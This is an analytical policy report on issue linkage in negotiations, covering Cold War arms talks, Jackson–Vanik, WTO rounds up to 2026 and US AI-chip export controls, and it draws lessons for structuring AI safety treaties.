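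Kissinger proposed a compromise in his private channel with Dobrynin on 9 January 1971. The two countries would sign an ABM agreement, not start building any more intercontinental missiles, and keep negotiating about offensive weapons. The Politburo accepted the principle in February, and the governments announced the outline on 20 May. A year later Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty and a five-year freeze on offensive missile launchers.

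This was substantive linkage, because a country that expects to face missile defences has a reason to build more missiles. Each side also had a programme that the other wanted to stop. But the terms were not very demanding. The freeze left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 intercontinental missiles, including some still under construction, and the United States with 1,054. It did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, which both countries later increased.

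Kissinger also tried to use other negotiations as leverage. He believed that Moscow was anxious for a result in the four-power talks on the status of West Berlin. Garrity and Mahan show that he was ready to delay those talks to get progress on SALT, even if the delay brought down the West German chancellor, Willy Brandt. He also told Nixon that if Moscow would not give way on SALT, "we will just stonewall" on the rest of the agenda. He thought the secret American approach to China would add to the pressure.

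In *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, Kissinger lists the results: the SALT outline in May 1971, an agreement on access to Berlin in September, the announcement of a summit in October and the summit itself in May 1972. That sequence fits his strategy of linkage, but it would also fit a Soviet government that wanted all of these things for its own reasons. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969, the arms race was expensive, and Brandt had signed treaties accepting Europe's post-war borders. Moscow also used linkage when it refused to bring the Berlin agreement into force until West Germany ratified those treaties.

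The best evidence for Nixon's approach comes from the weeks before the summit. On 8 May 1972 he announced that American forces were mining North Vietnam's harbours, which Soviet ships used. Moscow protested but did not cancel the summit, probably because it stood to lose an arms agreement, better trade and perhaps West German ratification, which was only days away. But it kept arming North Vietnam, which conquered South Vietnam in 1975.

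The two governments kept some safety measures separate from the main bargain. In September 1971, eight months before the SALT agreements, they signed one agreement to notify each other of accidents that might set off a nuclear war and another to improve the hotline between their capitals. Their negotiators had worked on both during SALT, but the governments signed them without waiting for the rest of the talks to finish. The incident channel for AI resembles these agreements more than it resembles SALT.

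### Okinawa and Taiwan

Nixon also used linkage against allies in the same years, and with Japan he got more of what he asked for. The Japanese prime minister, Eisaku Sato, had promised voters that the United States would return Okinawa. Nixon owed his nomination and election partly to southern politicians and textile companies, who wanted fewer Japanese imports. According to Musgrave, he decided to link the two issues around May 1969, against the advice of his economists and the State Department.

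At their meeting in November 1969, Nixon agreed to return Okinawa to Japan, and Sato secretly accepted American terms on the use of nuclear weapons there and promised to restrain textile exports. Kissinger and Sato's private envoy, Kei Wakaizumi, had arranged the deal by telephone and written a script for the meeting.

Sato could not deliver the textile limits for almost two years, because the exporters were an important part of his political coalition. The secrecy probably made this harder, since he could hardly ask the many Japanese who wanted Okinawa back to support a textile deal whose existence he denied. In the farm negotiations that Davis studied, by contrast, manufacturers who stood to gain from a package could press their government to accept it.

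In August 1971 Nixon imposed a surtax on imports, and he then gave Japan until 15 October to settle. Japan signed that day, and the Senate approved the Okinawa treaty on 10 November. When it signed, Japan faced the surtax, the prospect of import quotas and a possible delay over Okinawa, so it is hard to tell which pressure was decisive. Kissinger thought the United States might lose its bases on Okinawa if it refused to return the island, which made that threat risky to carry out. Musgrave attributes the result to all the threats together, and Okinawa alone had not been enough in 1970.

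Nixon would not press Taiwan in the same way. In April 1971 the treasury secretary, John Connally, suggested threatening to withdraw American troops from Taiwan and other textile exporters. Another adviser suggested offering Taiwan two or three submarines as an inducement. Nixon ruled out both because they might interfere with what he called a "much bigger game". Connally did not know that Nixon was secretly approaching the government in Beijing, which claimed Taiwan.

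In both cases the president controlled the link, as Musgrave's model of agenda control predicts. Nixon could make a bargain with Japan that most of his own government did not know about, and he could end the discussion about Taiwan in a few sentences. The Taiwan case also shows why outsiders may misjudge a refusal to link. Connally wanted to use the available leverage, but Nixon thought doing so would endanger a negotiation he valued far more than textiles.

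### Normal tariffs for free emigration

Congress took control of the next link from Nixon. In October 1972 his administration signed a trade agreement with Moscow, and the Nixon Presidential Materials Staff's *Tape Subject Log* shows its main parts on the agenda of a White House meeting with Soviet officials that month. The United States would grant Soviet goods most-favoured-nation status, meaning the normal tariffs it charged most countries. The Export-Import Bank, which lends foreign buyers money for American goods, would finance Soviet purchases. The Soviet Union would repay $722 million for American supplies from the Second World War, but most of that only if it received most-favoured-nation status.

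The tariff change needed congressional approval. In August 1972 Moscow had begun charging educated emigrants a tax, supposedly to recover the cost of their schooling. The tax fell mainly on Jews trying to leave for Israel. Jewish Virtual Library's *Jews In Former Soviet Union* describes this "diploma tax" as one of the causes of the Jackson–Vanik amendment. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed to deny normal tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. The president could waive the rule if he received assurances of freer emigration, but Congress could review the waiver.

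As a concession, Moscow stopped collecting the tax in the spring of 1973, while the proposal was still pending. Jackson kept the amendment and asked for more. Kissinger, by then secretary of state, wrote to him on 18 October 1974 with Soviet assurances that emigration would "rise promptly from the 1973 level" (quoted in Jewish Virtual Library). Jackson announced that he expected at least 60,000 emigrants a year. A week later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, wrote to Kissinger denying that Moscow had given any such assurance. Kissinger did not tell Congress about this letter, and Moscow published it in December.

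Congress passed the amendment two days later, as part of the Trade Act. At about the same time it adopted a proposal from Senator Adlai Stevenson III to cap new Export-Import Bank lending to the Soviet Union at $300 million over four years. *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that Soviet leaders had hoped for up to $40 billion in American credits. The cap was less than 1 per cent of that. On 10 January 1975, a week after President Ford signed the Trade Act, Moscow told Washington that it would not put the trade agreement into effect.

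The table gives rounded figures for Jewish emigration. Counts differ slightly between sources.

| Year | Emigrants | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 13,000 | SALT outline announced |
| 1972 | 31,700 | Moscow summit, trade agreement, diploma tax |
| 1973 | 34,800 | Tax dropped; House passes the amendment |
| 1974 | 20,200 | Congress completes the amendment and the credit cap |
| 1975 | 13,200 | Moscow rejects the trade agreement |
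| 1976 | 14,300 | Amendment and cap in force |
| 1979 | 51,300 | SALT II signed |
| 1980 | 21,500 | Year after the invasion of Afghanistan |
| 1984 | 900 | Most arms talks suspended |
| 1987 | 8,200 | INF Treaty signed |
| 1990 | 213,000 | Gorbachev's reforms and a collapsing economy |

Critics argue that the amendment backfired. An average of only 12,814 people a year left between 1975 and 1986, about a fifth of the number Jackson had named (Los Angeles Times, 1988). In *One-in-three Chance to Emigrate* (1976), Shindler thought the Soviet authorities were deliberately holding the number at about 14,000.

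The timing complicates this argument. According to *Soviet Emigration Highlights*, an American government summary, the number of emigrants fell from 34,780 in 1973 to 20,200 in 1974 and 13,209 in 1975. About two thirds of the fall came before the amendment became law. The Los Angeles Times argued that Moscow was already reacting to the growing likelihood that the amendment would pass. It also pointed out that rising oil prices had increased Soviet export earnings, which made American trade less valuable to Moscow. The October 1973 war between Israel and its neighbours may also have made some families less keen to move to Israel.

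Defenders of the amendment point to the later peaks in emigration. The encyclopedia entry credits it with the rises of 1978–79 and 1989–91, when Moscow again wanted American trade. The increase to 51,300 is hard to explain if Soviet leaders were too offended by the amendment to respond to it. But Soviet leaders also wanted the Senate to approve a new arms treaty in 1979, and by 1990 Gorbachev was relaxing many controls while economic collapse gave people more reason to leave.

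The amendment cannot explain these swings, because it stayed in force while emigration fell below 1,000 a year and then rose above 200,000. Emigration tracked the general state of U.S.-Soviet relations more closely, as JTA's *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations* also describes. The amendment may have mattered when Moscow thought it could get a waiver, which would mean it worked better as an offer than as a penalty. If so, the Stevenson cap did serious damage, because it showed Soviet leaders that they would get little money even if they complied.

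The number of emigrants is also an imperfect measure of freedom to leave. The Wende Museum's *The Education Tax and the Jackson-Vanik Amendment* notes that in the early 1970s the authorities refused more people permission to leave while also letting more go. Moscow could raise the total without giving anyone a right to emigrate. An AI commitment that counted tested models or reported incidents would have a similar weakness, since a government could reach the required number while withholding the cases that mattered most.

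Congress gained power over the link by writing it into law. Buyon's thesis on the campaign quotes an organiser who said that everything in relations with Moscow would happen "against the background of that law". Senators could be sure that no president would quietly trade the issue away. But Kissinger could no longer promise Moscow a reward, and Moscow could no longer make a quiet concession without appearing to give in to Congress. A president who offered China looser chip controls for AI commitments would face the same problem if Congress had set its own conditions for loosening them.

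### SALT II, the Horn of Africa and Afghanistan

President Jimmy Carter, who took office in 1977, wanted to keep arms control separate from other disputes. His administration was negotiating SALT II, a treaty to replace the missile freeze with equal limits on each side's missile launchers and heavy bombers. In July 1977, Somalia invaded the Ogaden, a region of Ethiopia. Moscow airlifted large quantities of weapons to Ethiopia, and Cuba sent more than 10,000 troops.

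Carter's advisers disagreed about how to respond. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, wanted to penalize Moscow, while Secretary of State Vance wanted to protect SALT. In March 1978 Carter said that Soviet conduct would make a treaty harder to ratify, and that Moscow, not Washington, had created this link. Vance told senators that there was no linkage. The negotiations continued while Ethiopia drove the Somalis out that month with Soviet and Cuban help.

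The fighting in the Ogaden helped convince many Americans that Moscow was exploiting better relations. This mattered because Carter needed two thirds of the Senate to approve SALT II. Brzezinski later wrote that SALT lay buried in the sands of the Ogaden, but that gives one conflict too much weight, since Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty in June 1979, more than a year after the fighting.

An even less important dispute then held up the treaty. In August 1979 American intelligence identified a Soviet brigade of two to three thousand soldiers in Cuba. Frank Church, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and faced a hard re-election campaign, said that the Senate would not approve SALT II while the brigade stayed. Soviet troops turned out to have been there since 1962. Moscow did not remove them, and the affair took up several weeks that senators might have spent debating the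 treaty. This is a clear case of the hostage problem, since the brigade had nothing to do with strategic missiles and neither president had wanted to link the two.

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan at the end of December 1979. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to postpone consideration of the SALT II treaty, and the Senate never voted on it. He also restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union and led a boycott of the Moscow Olympics. Soviet forces stayed in Afghanistan until 1989.

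The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended SALT II's chances of ratification, which were already poor. Church's Foreign Relations Committee had approved the treaty by only nine votes to six, and most members of the Armed Services Committee had backed a report criticising its terms. Many opponents thought it left the Soviet Union with too many large missiles, an objection that better Soviet behaviour in Africa or Asia would not have removed. Soviet leaders could see that the treaty was in trouble before they decided to invade. If they expected to lose it anyway, the threat of losing it could not have deterred them.

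Shelving SALT II did less harm than it might have, because both governments broadly kept to its limits without ratifying it. President Ronald Reagan had called the treaty fatally flawed, yet he did not exceed its ceilings until late 1986. Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite and could add more if the other did. Informal restraint would be harder to maintain for AI, because neither side could check on the other as easily.

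### Reykjavik and the INF Treaty

Moscow made the next link, between missiles and space weapons. In 1983 Reagan began the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defences against ballistic missiles, including weapons in space. Soviet leaders feared that a country with such defences could strike first. When the two sides resumed nuclear talks in 1985, they agreed to consider space weapons, long-range missiles and intermediate-range missiles "in their interrelationship". This wording let Moscow withhold agreement on missiles until it was satisfied with the terms on space weapons.

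Gorbachev offered Reagan a package at Reykjavik in October 1986. It would halve long-range nuclear weapons and remove all Soviet and American intermediate-range missiles from Europe, but Reagan would have to confine SDI to the laboratory for ten years. By the second day the two leaders were discussing eliminating all nuclear weapons. Reagan offered not to deploy missile defences for ten years but would not give up testing outside the laboratory, and the meeting ended without an agreement.

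The issues in this link were at least as closely related in substance as those Kissinger had linked in 1971. The difference was how much each president valued the system he was asked to limit. Nixon was willing to trade away most of a missile defence system that Congress might not have funded. Reagan saw SDI as a way to make nuclear missiles obsolete and would not give it up for any reduction in Soviet missiles. A package of closely related issues can still fail if one party will not trade its part on any terms.

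The package still had some value because each side had revealed how far it would go on missiles, and Gorbachev would have found it hard to withdraw his offers later. The two delegations had also agreed on ceilings of 1,600 launchers and bombers and 6,000 warheads, and the START treaty of 1991 included the same limits.

Within months, several of Gorbachev's advisers wanted to negotiate the issues in the package separately. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, argued publicly that missile defences would not work well enough to justify holding up missile cuts. The Politburo discussed the question on 26 February 1987, and two days later Gorbachev offered a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December, although SDI continued. The treaty banned ground-launched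 missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991.

The sequence makes a strong case for untying, but untying was not enough by itself. Separate talks on intermediate-range missiles with no formal tie to missile defence ran from 1981 to 1983 and failed. By 1987, American Pershing II missiles had arrived in West Germany, minutes' flight from Soviet territory, so Moscow had more to gain from a ban. Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending, and he accepted inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused. Reagan wanted a success after the scandal over secret arms sales to Iran. By then, the link to SDI was probably the main remaining obstacle.

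Moscow also lost little by untying these missiles from SDI. Reagan meant SDI chiefly to stop long-range missiles, so giving up shorter-range ones would not make the Soviet Union more vulnerable to it. Gorbachev kept the link for long-range missiles, where it mattered more, until September 1989. If China tied an AI testing agreement to chip controls, a similar division might help. Beijing could drop the link for commitments whose burden did not depend on chips, such as reporting incidents, and keep it for limits on training large models.

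Reagan could not have removed the link himself without accepting Gorbachev's condition, and he gained by waiting. Waiting would have been a worse strategy if the missiles had been growing more dangerous every month. Gorbachev dropped the condition only two days after the Politburo meeting, but Congress did not exempt Russia from the Jackson–Vanik amendment until 2012, two decades after Russians had become free to emigrate.

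## All-or-nothing trade rounds, from Uruguay to Doha

Gorbachev could separate missile cuts from missile defence within days because he needed only his own government's consent. World trade talks involve more than a hundred governments and about twenty subjects, and a dispute over one subject can stop progress on all the others. Since 1986 these talks have mostly followed the single undertaking, the rule that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed and that every member accepts the whole result. Under this rule, governments completed the Uruguay Round, which created the World Trade Organization, but failed to complete the Doha Round.

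### From optional codes to one package

Before 1995 the main rules of world trade came from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty that governments extended in long negotiations called rounds. In the Tokyo Round of 1973 to 1979 they wrote separate codes, and each government chose which to sign. Patel (2003), in *Single Undertaking*, a paper for an organisation of developing countries, lists six codes on matters such as subsidies, customs valuation and government purchasing, and three more on aircraft, dairy products and beef. Some rich countries joined them all, while many developing countries joined none. Patel explains that the codes did little about textile quotas or farm subsidies, and that the major traders had negotiated the codes among themselves.

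Optional codes let a reluctant country stay out without stopping the rest. But a government that cares little about a code has no reason to sign it, since signing wins it no concessions on other subjects. American officials also complained that countries outside the codes enjoyed many of the benefits.

Accounts differ on how the single undertaking replaced this system. Wolfe (2008), in *Arguing and bargaining in the WTO*, reports one view that negotiators put the phrase into the 1986 launch declaration to get around Brazil and India, which wanted to keep services out of the GATT talks. Patel notes that the phrase appeared only in the declaration's section on goods, which kept services separate. Wolfe also reports the view that American negotiators turned to the rule in 1990 to avoid another set of optional codes. By 2005, all but two of the WTO's more than thirty agreements bound all 148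 members, according to Pauwelyn (2005), in *The Transformation of World Trade*.

### The Uruguay Round exchange

In the Uruguay Round, which ran from 1986 to 1994, rich exporters sought and won rules on intellectual property and on services such as banking and telecommunications. The intellectual property agreement, TRIPS, obliges members to grant patents lasting at least twenty years, even on medicines, which many developing countries had refused to patent. In return, rich countries promised to phase out quotas on imported clothing and textiles by 2005 and to limit farm subsidies and tariffs.

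Patents and clothing are unrelated in substance, so this linkage was tactical. Farm trade was the source of much of the package's political difficulty and much of its value. Linking it to industrial goods helped to open farm markets, as Davis found, but also delayed everything else. Ministers had planned to finish the round in Brussels in December 1990. It took three more years because the European Community would not cut farm support far enough and several Latin American delegations refused to go on without a farm deal.

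*In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg 2002) gives a less flattering account of how the round ended. Steinberg argues that governments open trade rounds by bargaining under the formal rules, in which every member counts equally, but that the strongest ones close them by using their power. The United States and the European Community joined the new WTO and withdrew from the GATT of 1947, which ended their old market-access commitments to any country that did not join the WTO. A developing country that disliked the patent rules therefore had to accept the whole package or lose its guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets.

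Both accounts are probably right, but about different countries. India and Pakistan had large textile industries and could expect something for their concessions. Many African countries exported few textiles and owned few patents, so the threat of losing market access, not the exchange, explains why they signed. Some governments also hoped that stronger WTO rules would restrain Washington from imposing trade sanctions unilaterally.

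In early estimates, rich countries gained most from the agreement. The GATT secretariat predicted in 1994 that it would add $510 billion a year to world income by 2005, including $164 billion for the European Union, $122 billion for the United States and $116 billion for all developing and former communist countries together. Other models of the time gave a world total nearer $100 to $200 billion. Such models mainly covered trade in goods. The World Bank later estimated that the patent rules, once fully applied, would bring the United States about $19 billion a year in extra payments from abroad, while China and South Korea would each pay out billions more than they received.

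The timing was also uneven. Most developing countries had to apply the patent rules by 2000 or 2005, but importers could keep quotas on about half of their textile trade until the last day of the ten-year phase-out. Wolfe writes that many people came to see the bargain as lopsided and that complaints about its implementation slowed the launch of another round in the late 1990s.

### Cancún, 2003

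WTO members launched the Doha Round in November 2001 and gave themselves until 1 January 2005 to finish it. The package had about 20 subjects, and each country was to approve them all with a single signature, as *Round Texts and related documents* explains. The WTO's launch declaration exempted only the dispute settlement talks from this requirement. It also let governments put early agreements into effect before the round ended, but they made little use of this for ten years.

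Four possible subjects caused trouble from the start: foreign investment, competition policy, openness in government purchasing, and trade facilitation (simpler and faster customs procedures). Members called them the Singapore issues, after the 1996 conference that had taken them up. Under the declaration, talks on each would begin only if ministers agreed "by explicit consensus" at their next conference on how to conduct them.

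That conference met in Cancún, Mexico, in September 2003. The European Union, Japan and South Korea wanted to negotiate on the Singapore issues. Many African and other poor countries refused because they had just taken on one set of rules they could barely afford to apply. On the last day the European Union offered to drop investment and competition. African governments still rejected all four issues, South Korea still insisted on all four, and the Mexican chairman closed the conference.

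Ministers had not yet tried to settle their differences over farming. Brazil, India and China led a new group that opposed a joint American and European farm proposal, and four West African countries wanted the United States to end its cotton subsidies, so the conference might have failed over agriculture the next day. But in July 2004 members dropped three of the Singapore issues, kept trade facilitation, and resumed the round. This fits Sebenius's point that removing an issue can restore a bargaining range as well as destroy one.

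### Geneva, July 2008

Dropping those issues left the central exchange, in which rich countries would cut farm subsidies and tariffs while larger developing countries cut industrial tariffs. In 2005 ministers agreed that the two sets of cuts should be comparably ambitious. But the chairman of the industrial talks, quoted by Wolfe, complained that members had not agreed on how to measure the balance and insisted on judging it for themselves. When talks stalled in June 2007, Brazil's foreign minister said that the "exchange rate being asked was too high".

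Ministers from the main trading countries met in Geneva in July 2008 and came closer to a Doha deal than at any other time. Pascal Lamy, the WTO's director-general, reported afterwards that positions had converged on 18 of the 20 topics on his list. He said the talks had broken down on the nineteenth, a safeguard that would let developing countries raise farm tariffs temporarily when imports surged. Under a compromise proposal, these countries could exceed their existing tariff ceilings only after imports had risen by 40 per cent. India wanted a much lower threshold to protect its small farmers, and China and many other developing countries supported it. The United States feared that a lower threshold would let developing countries block ordinary growth in trade. Ministers never reached the twentieth topic, cotton.

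The failure delayed agreements unrelated to import surges. The European Union and Latin American exporters had agreed that month to settle a long dispute over banana tariffs, but did not finalize the agreement until December 2009. In 2005 rich countries had promised to end farm export subsidies by 2013 as part of a completed round. Because the round was not completed, WTO members did not adopt a ban until December 2015.

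Part of the difficulty is the number of topics. If each of 20 topics independently has a 95 per cent chance of being settled, all 20 will be settled only about 36 per cent of the time. In practice the chances are not independent, since a concession on one topic can secure agreement on another. The 18 settled topics may also have been less settled than they looked, because a government can be generous with a provisional concession that it expects to withdraw if the package fails.

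Wolfe defended the single undertaking just before the Geneva meeting. He pointed out that separate talks on agriculture and services had begun in 2000 and had made no progress until they became part of the round. The rule also gives small countries a veto that larger ones cannot easily ignore. He suggested that the agreements groups of members made in the 1990s on telecommunications, financial services and information technology might have contributed to Doha's troubles, because the industries that wanted them then had less reason to press their governments for a wider deal. His argument explains why governments keep farming inside a package, but it gives them little reason to delay a deal on bananas until the whole package is agreed.

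### Taking issues out

In December 2011 ministers accepted that the Doha Round had reached an impasse and agreed to look for subjects they could finish early. They chose trade facilitation and completed an agreement on it at their conference in Bali in December 2013, the first new agreement among all members since the WTO began. Most countries gain from faster customs at their own borders, even if other countries don't speed up theirs. Developing countries could also set their own timetables for many of the obligations and delay the hardest ones until they received help.

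Even so, the customs agreement was linked to another issue. India had accepted the Bali decisions partly in exchange for temporary legal protection of its public food stocks. In July 2014 it blocked the agreement's formal adoption because it wanted faster progress on a permanent solution. The United States and India settled the dispute in November, and the agreement took effect in 2017. The dispute delayed adoption by about four months, compared with the ten years that trade facilitation had already spent inside the Doha package. By October 2026 members were completing a second review of how the agreement was working, according to EconoTimes' *WTO members seek year-end agreement on trade facilitation review* (2026).

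Fisheries subsidies took longer. They had been on the Doha agenda since 2001, but members reached an agreement only in June 2022, as part of a small package that also covered vaccine patents and food supplies. According to IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes*, the agreement bans subsidies for illegal fishing, for fishing depleted stocks without efforts to restore them, and for unregulated fishing on the high seas. It does not cover the larger subsidies that fund oversized fleets and overfishing.

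To keep up the pressure for those harder rules, negotiators included a clause that ends the agreement after four years if members have not adopted them by then, unless members decide otherwise. The agreement took effect in September 2025. Full talks will restart only in 2027, according to Trade β Blog's *Chair calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete, detailed* (2026). If the talks fail, members could lose a useful agreement without getting a better one.

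### Yaoundé, 2026

By the time ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, hardly anyone expected to finish the Doha Round, but they created a new all-or-nothing package. Its central item was a promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded books and software. Members had renewed this moratorium regularly since 1998, according to IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026).

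The United States wanted to make the moratorium permanent, while several developing countries wanted to remain free to tax digital trade. According to IISD's experts, members made adopting a WTO reform plan conditional on a deal about digital duties. Some developing countries also demanded that a second moratorium, which prevents certain legal complaints about intellectual property, last as long as the first.

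The conference ended without a deal on any of the three. USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blames Brazil and Turkey for blocking an extension of the moratorium to the end of 2030 that 164 members had accepted. Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026) instead stresses that Washington refused a short extension, when Brazil would accept only about two years. Either way, the governments were a few years apart on the expiry date, and the moratorium lapsed after 28 years.

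The reform plan is an unusually clear case of the hostage problem because, by the American account, every member endorsed it. But the loss was modest, since the plan mainly set out what members would discuss next. Three less contentious decisions did pass, on fisheries talks, small economies, and help for developing countries with food safety and product standards. Ministers had already approved two of these in substance before the conference, according to the director-general's closing statement, reprinted in *MC14 Reactions* (2026). Members addressed Indonesia's concerns about the fisheries decision by circulating its statement as an official document.

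Turkey dropped its opposition to the extension in May, but the moratorium had still not been revived in October, when Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reported that another meeting had ended without results. Meanwhile, the United States had started its own agreement on digital duties among willing countries. Its ambassador said Washington would not "sit idly" and wait for all 166 members, The Nation reported.

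Groups of willing members face a different obstacle, because they need every member's consent to bring their agreements into the WTO. India alone was blocking an investment agreement with 129 participants. Another group finished a text on electronic commerce in 2024 but could not get it adopted. In March 2026 the group's 67 members decided to apply it provisionally, according to the European Parliament's *Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026). Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that the United States then objected, saying the WTO's director-general had no authority even to act as the agreement's official keeper.

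### What had changed since Uruguay

The single undertaking was much the same in both rounds, so it alone cannot explain why Uruguay succeeded and Doha failed. Several other conditions differed.

| Condition | Uruguay Round | Doha Round |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 123 | 151 by 2008 |
| Cost of refusing the package | Loss of guaranteed access to American and European markets | None: existing rights continued |
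| Governments whose consent was essential | Mainly the United States and the European Community | Also Brazil, China and India |
| What rich exporters still lacked | Rules on patents and services | Mostly deeper market access |
| Other routes to trade deals | Few | Many bilateral and regional agreements |

Two rounds are too few to show which difference mattered most, but the strongest candidate is how much a country lost by refusing. After 1995, a country that rejected a new package kept everything it had won in the old one. Washington and Brussels could not easily repeat their manoeuvre either, because leaving the WTO would have meant giving up the patent and services rules they had worked to get. Growing membership is a weaker explanation, because the breakdown in July 2008 came from a disagreement among a few large countries, which might have failed to agree on the same safeguard even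 if they had negotiated alone.

### One AI treaty or several

A comprehensive AI treaty might cover testing, incident reporting, military use, limits on development, chip supply and help for poorer countries. If its members adopted the single undertaking, a dispute over chip supply could hold up incident reporting, just as the dispute over import surges in the Doha round held up a deal on bananas. The package would be easier to conclude if the United States and China first agreed on it and then made access to chips and advanced models conditional on joining. But that pressure could not produce the initial agreement between the two countries.

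This kind of pressure can also cause problems after the signing. Governments that felt forced into the Uruguay package were slow to apply parts of it and resisted new talks. A reluctant government could hide poor testing of AI models more easily than it could hide a missing patent law.

Incident reporting and shared testing methods resemble trade facilitation, because a country gains from them even if little else is settled. Governments have good reason to agree on these separately, and to offer technical help to countries that cannot yet carry them out. Limits on AI development are more like farm subsidies. A few powerful countries would have to give up a lot and will probably want something in return, so negotiating on limits alone could go as badly as the farm talks of 2000.

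Wolfe's point about the 1990s also applies to AI. Companies that want common testing rules, so that they can sell the same model everywhere, might support a package that included some limits on development. Once they had the rules, they would have less reason to accept the limits. This is a real drawback of settling the easy subjects first, but holding back incident reporting to preserve that incentive would leave governments less prepared for an accident in the meantime. Negotiators took 21 years to settle the easier half of the fisheries talks, while AI developers release stronger models every few months.

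An expiry clause like the one in the fisheries agreement could keep some pressure on governments to negotiate limits. Attaching the clause to a benefit, such as easier access to chips, would be safer than attaching it to an incident channel. A first AI treaty could also allow any group of members to make further agreements among themselves, so that one government could not keep 129 others waiting.

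## AI chips as a bargaining concession, 2022–2026

Since 2025 the United States has bargained with access to AI chips, relaxing or suspending export controls in return for rare earths, a share of sales revenue and foreign investment. None of the published terms between Washington and Beijing exchanges chips for a promise about AI safety.

### The controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued a rule requiring licences to sell China advanced AI chips, computers containing them and the machines that make them. The chip controls took effect two weeks later, and the bureau said it would refuse most chip applications by default. Its stated concern was that the Chinese state might use AI for military power and surveillance, not that AI systems might behave dangerously. The rule set no conditions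 that China could meet to have the controls lifted.

The bureau did set terms that same day on a smaller matter, the visits American officials sometimes make to check that foreign buyers use controlled goods as declared. These visits need the host government's permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) describes a new policy for governments that block them. After 60 days the bureau would put the buyer on a warning list, and after another 60 it could move the buyer to the Entity List, whose members need a licence for most American technology. In December 2022 the bureau took about two dozen Chinese companies off the warning list because Beijing had let the checks go ahead. This is a clear case of China allowing inspections to keep access to technology. The link was narrow, and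 each side could easily see whether the other had done its part.

Nvidia responded to the chip controls by designing weaker chips for China that stayed within the limits. When Washington lowered the limits in October 2023, the company designed an even weaker chip to comply, the H20, which became the first chip that Washington used as a bargaining concession.

### What each side gave

The table lists the main steps since then and how good the evidence is that one was given for the other.

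| Date | American step | Chinese step | Evidence of an exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–July 2025 | Lifts some export controls, then the H20 ban | Eases rare-earth exports | Strong: two American cabinet members described it as one |
| August 2025 | Licenses H20 sales for 15% of the revenue | None | Strong, but with chip companies, not China |
| November 2025 | Suspends a rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies | Suspends new rare-earth controls | Strong: both governments announced it |
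| December 2025 – January 2026 | Allows H200 sales for 25% of the revenue | None announced | Strong for Nvidia, weak for China |
| 9 November 2026 | Extends its suspension to 10 January 2027 | Extends its suspension by two months | Strong: part of the truce extension |
| 16 November 2026 | Restricts remote access to chips | Protests | None: only the timing suggests one |

### The H20 and rare earths

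In April 2025 China and the United States each restricted exports that the other needed. On 4 April, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. On 9 April the American government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and on 14 April it said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The report also quotes a group that believed the Chinese company Tencent was already using H20s to train a large model, very likely in breach of older controls on supercomputers.

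The two governments agreed to cut tariffs in Geneva in May, but rare earth shipments remained slow. According to *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, China used licensing delays to bring the Americans back to negotiations as American factories began shutting down. Washington meanwhile suspended some sales of jet-engine parts and semiconductor technology. After talks in London in June, the United States said it would lift certain export controls in return for easier access to rare earths.

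It is less certain that the H20 was part of that bargain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in June that the deal was not a quid pro quo, citing the H20 ban as proof that the administration was tightening controls. A month later, after Nvidia announced that sales would resume, he called the ban "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Reuters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets" (Malay Mail, 2025).

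The matching accounts from two cabinet members are good evidence of an exchange, but both had a reason to present the reversal as a bargain because critics were calling it a gift. China's commerce ministry did not mention rare earths when it confirmed the framework in June, according to Fortune (2025). The administration also had commercial reasons to allow H20 sales. Lutnick wanted Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", and Bessent did not want the world to adopt the standards of Huawei, the Chinese company that makes rival chips. If officials already wanted the chip sold, they gave up little by including it in the deal. Still, Chinese pressure had probably played a role, according to another Fortune (2025) article.

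On 11 August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its American competitor AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from chip sales to China. He had asked Nvidia for 20 per cent in exchange for the licences, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, negotiated him down (Fortune (2025)). The payment did not reduce whatever military risk had justified the ban.

Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips. By late September, China's internet regulator had again told them not to buy from Nvidia, according to the introduction to *Chips and Soybeans*, a ChinaFile discussion among China specialists. One contributor thought China was pressing Nvidia to gain leverage over Huang, who had influence with Trump. Chinese officials may also have been holding out for better chips. Whatever the reason, the H20 was probably a small part of what China got for its magnets.

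### The autumn truce

On 30 September 2025 the Commerce Department published the affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any company at least half owned by them. The rule would have affected thousands of Chinese firms. On 9 October China announced much wider rare-earth controls, including on some goods made abroad with Chinese materials. Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff.

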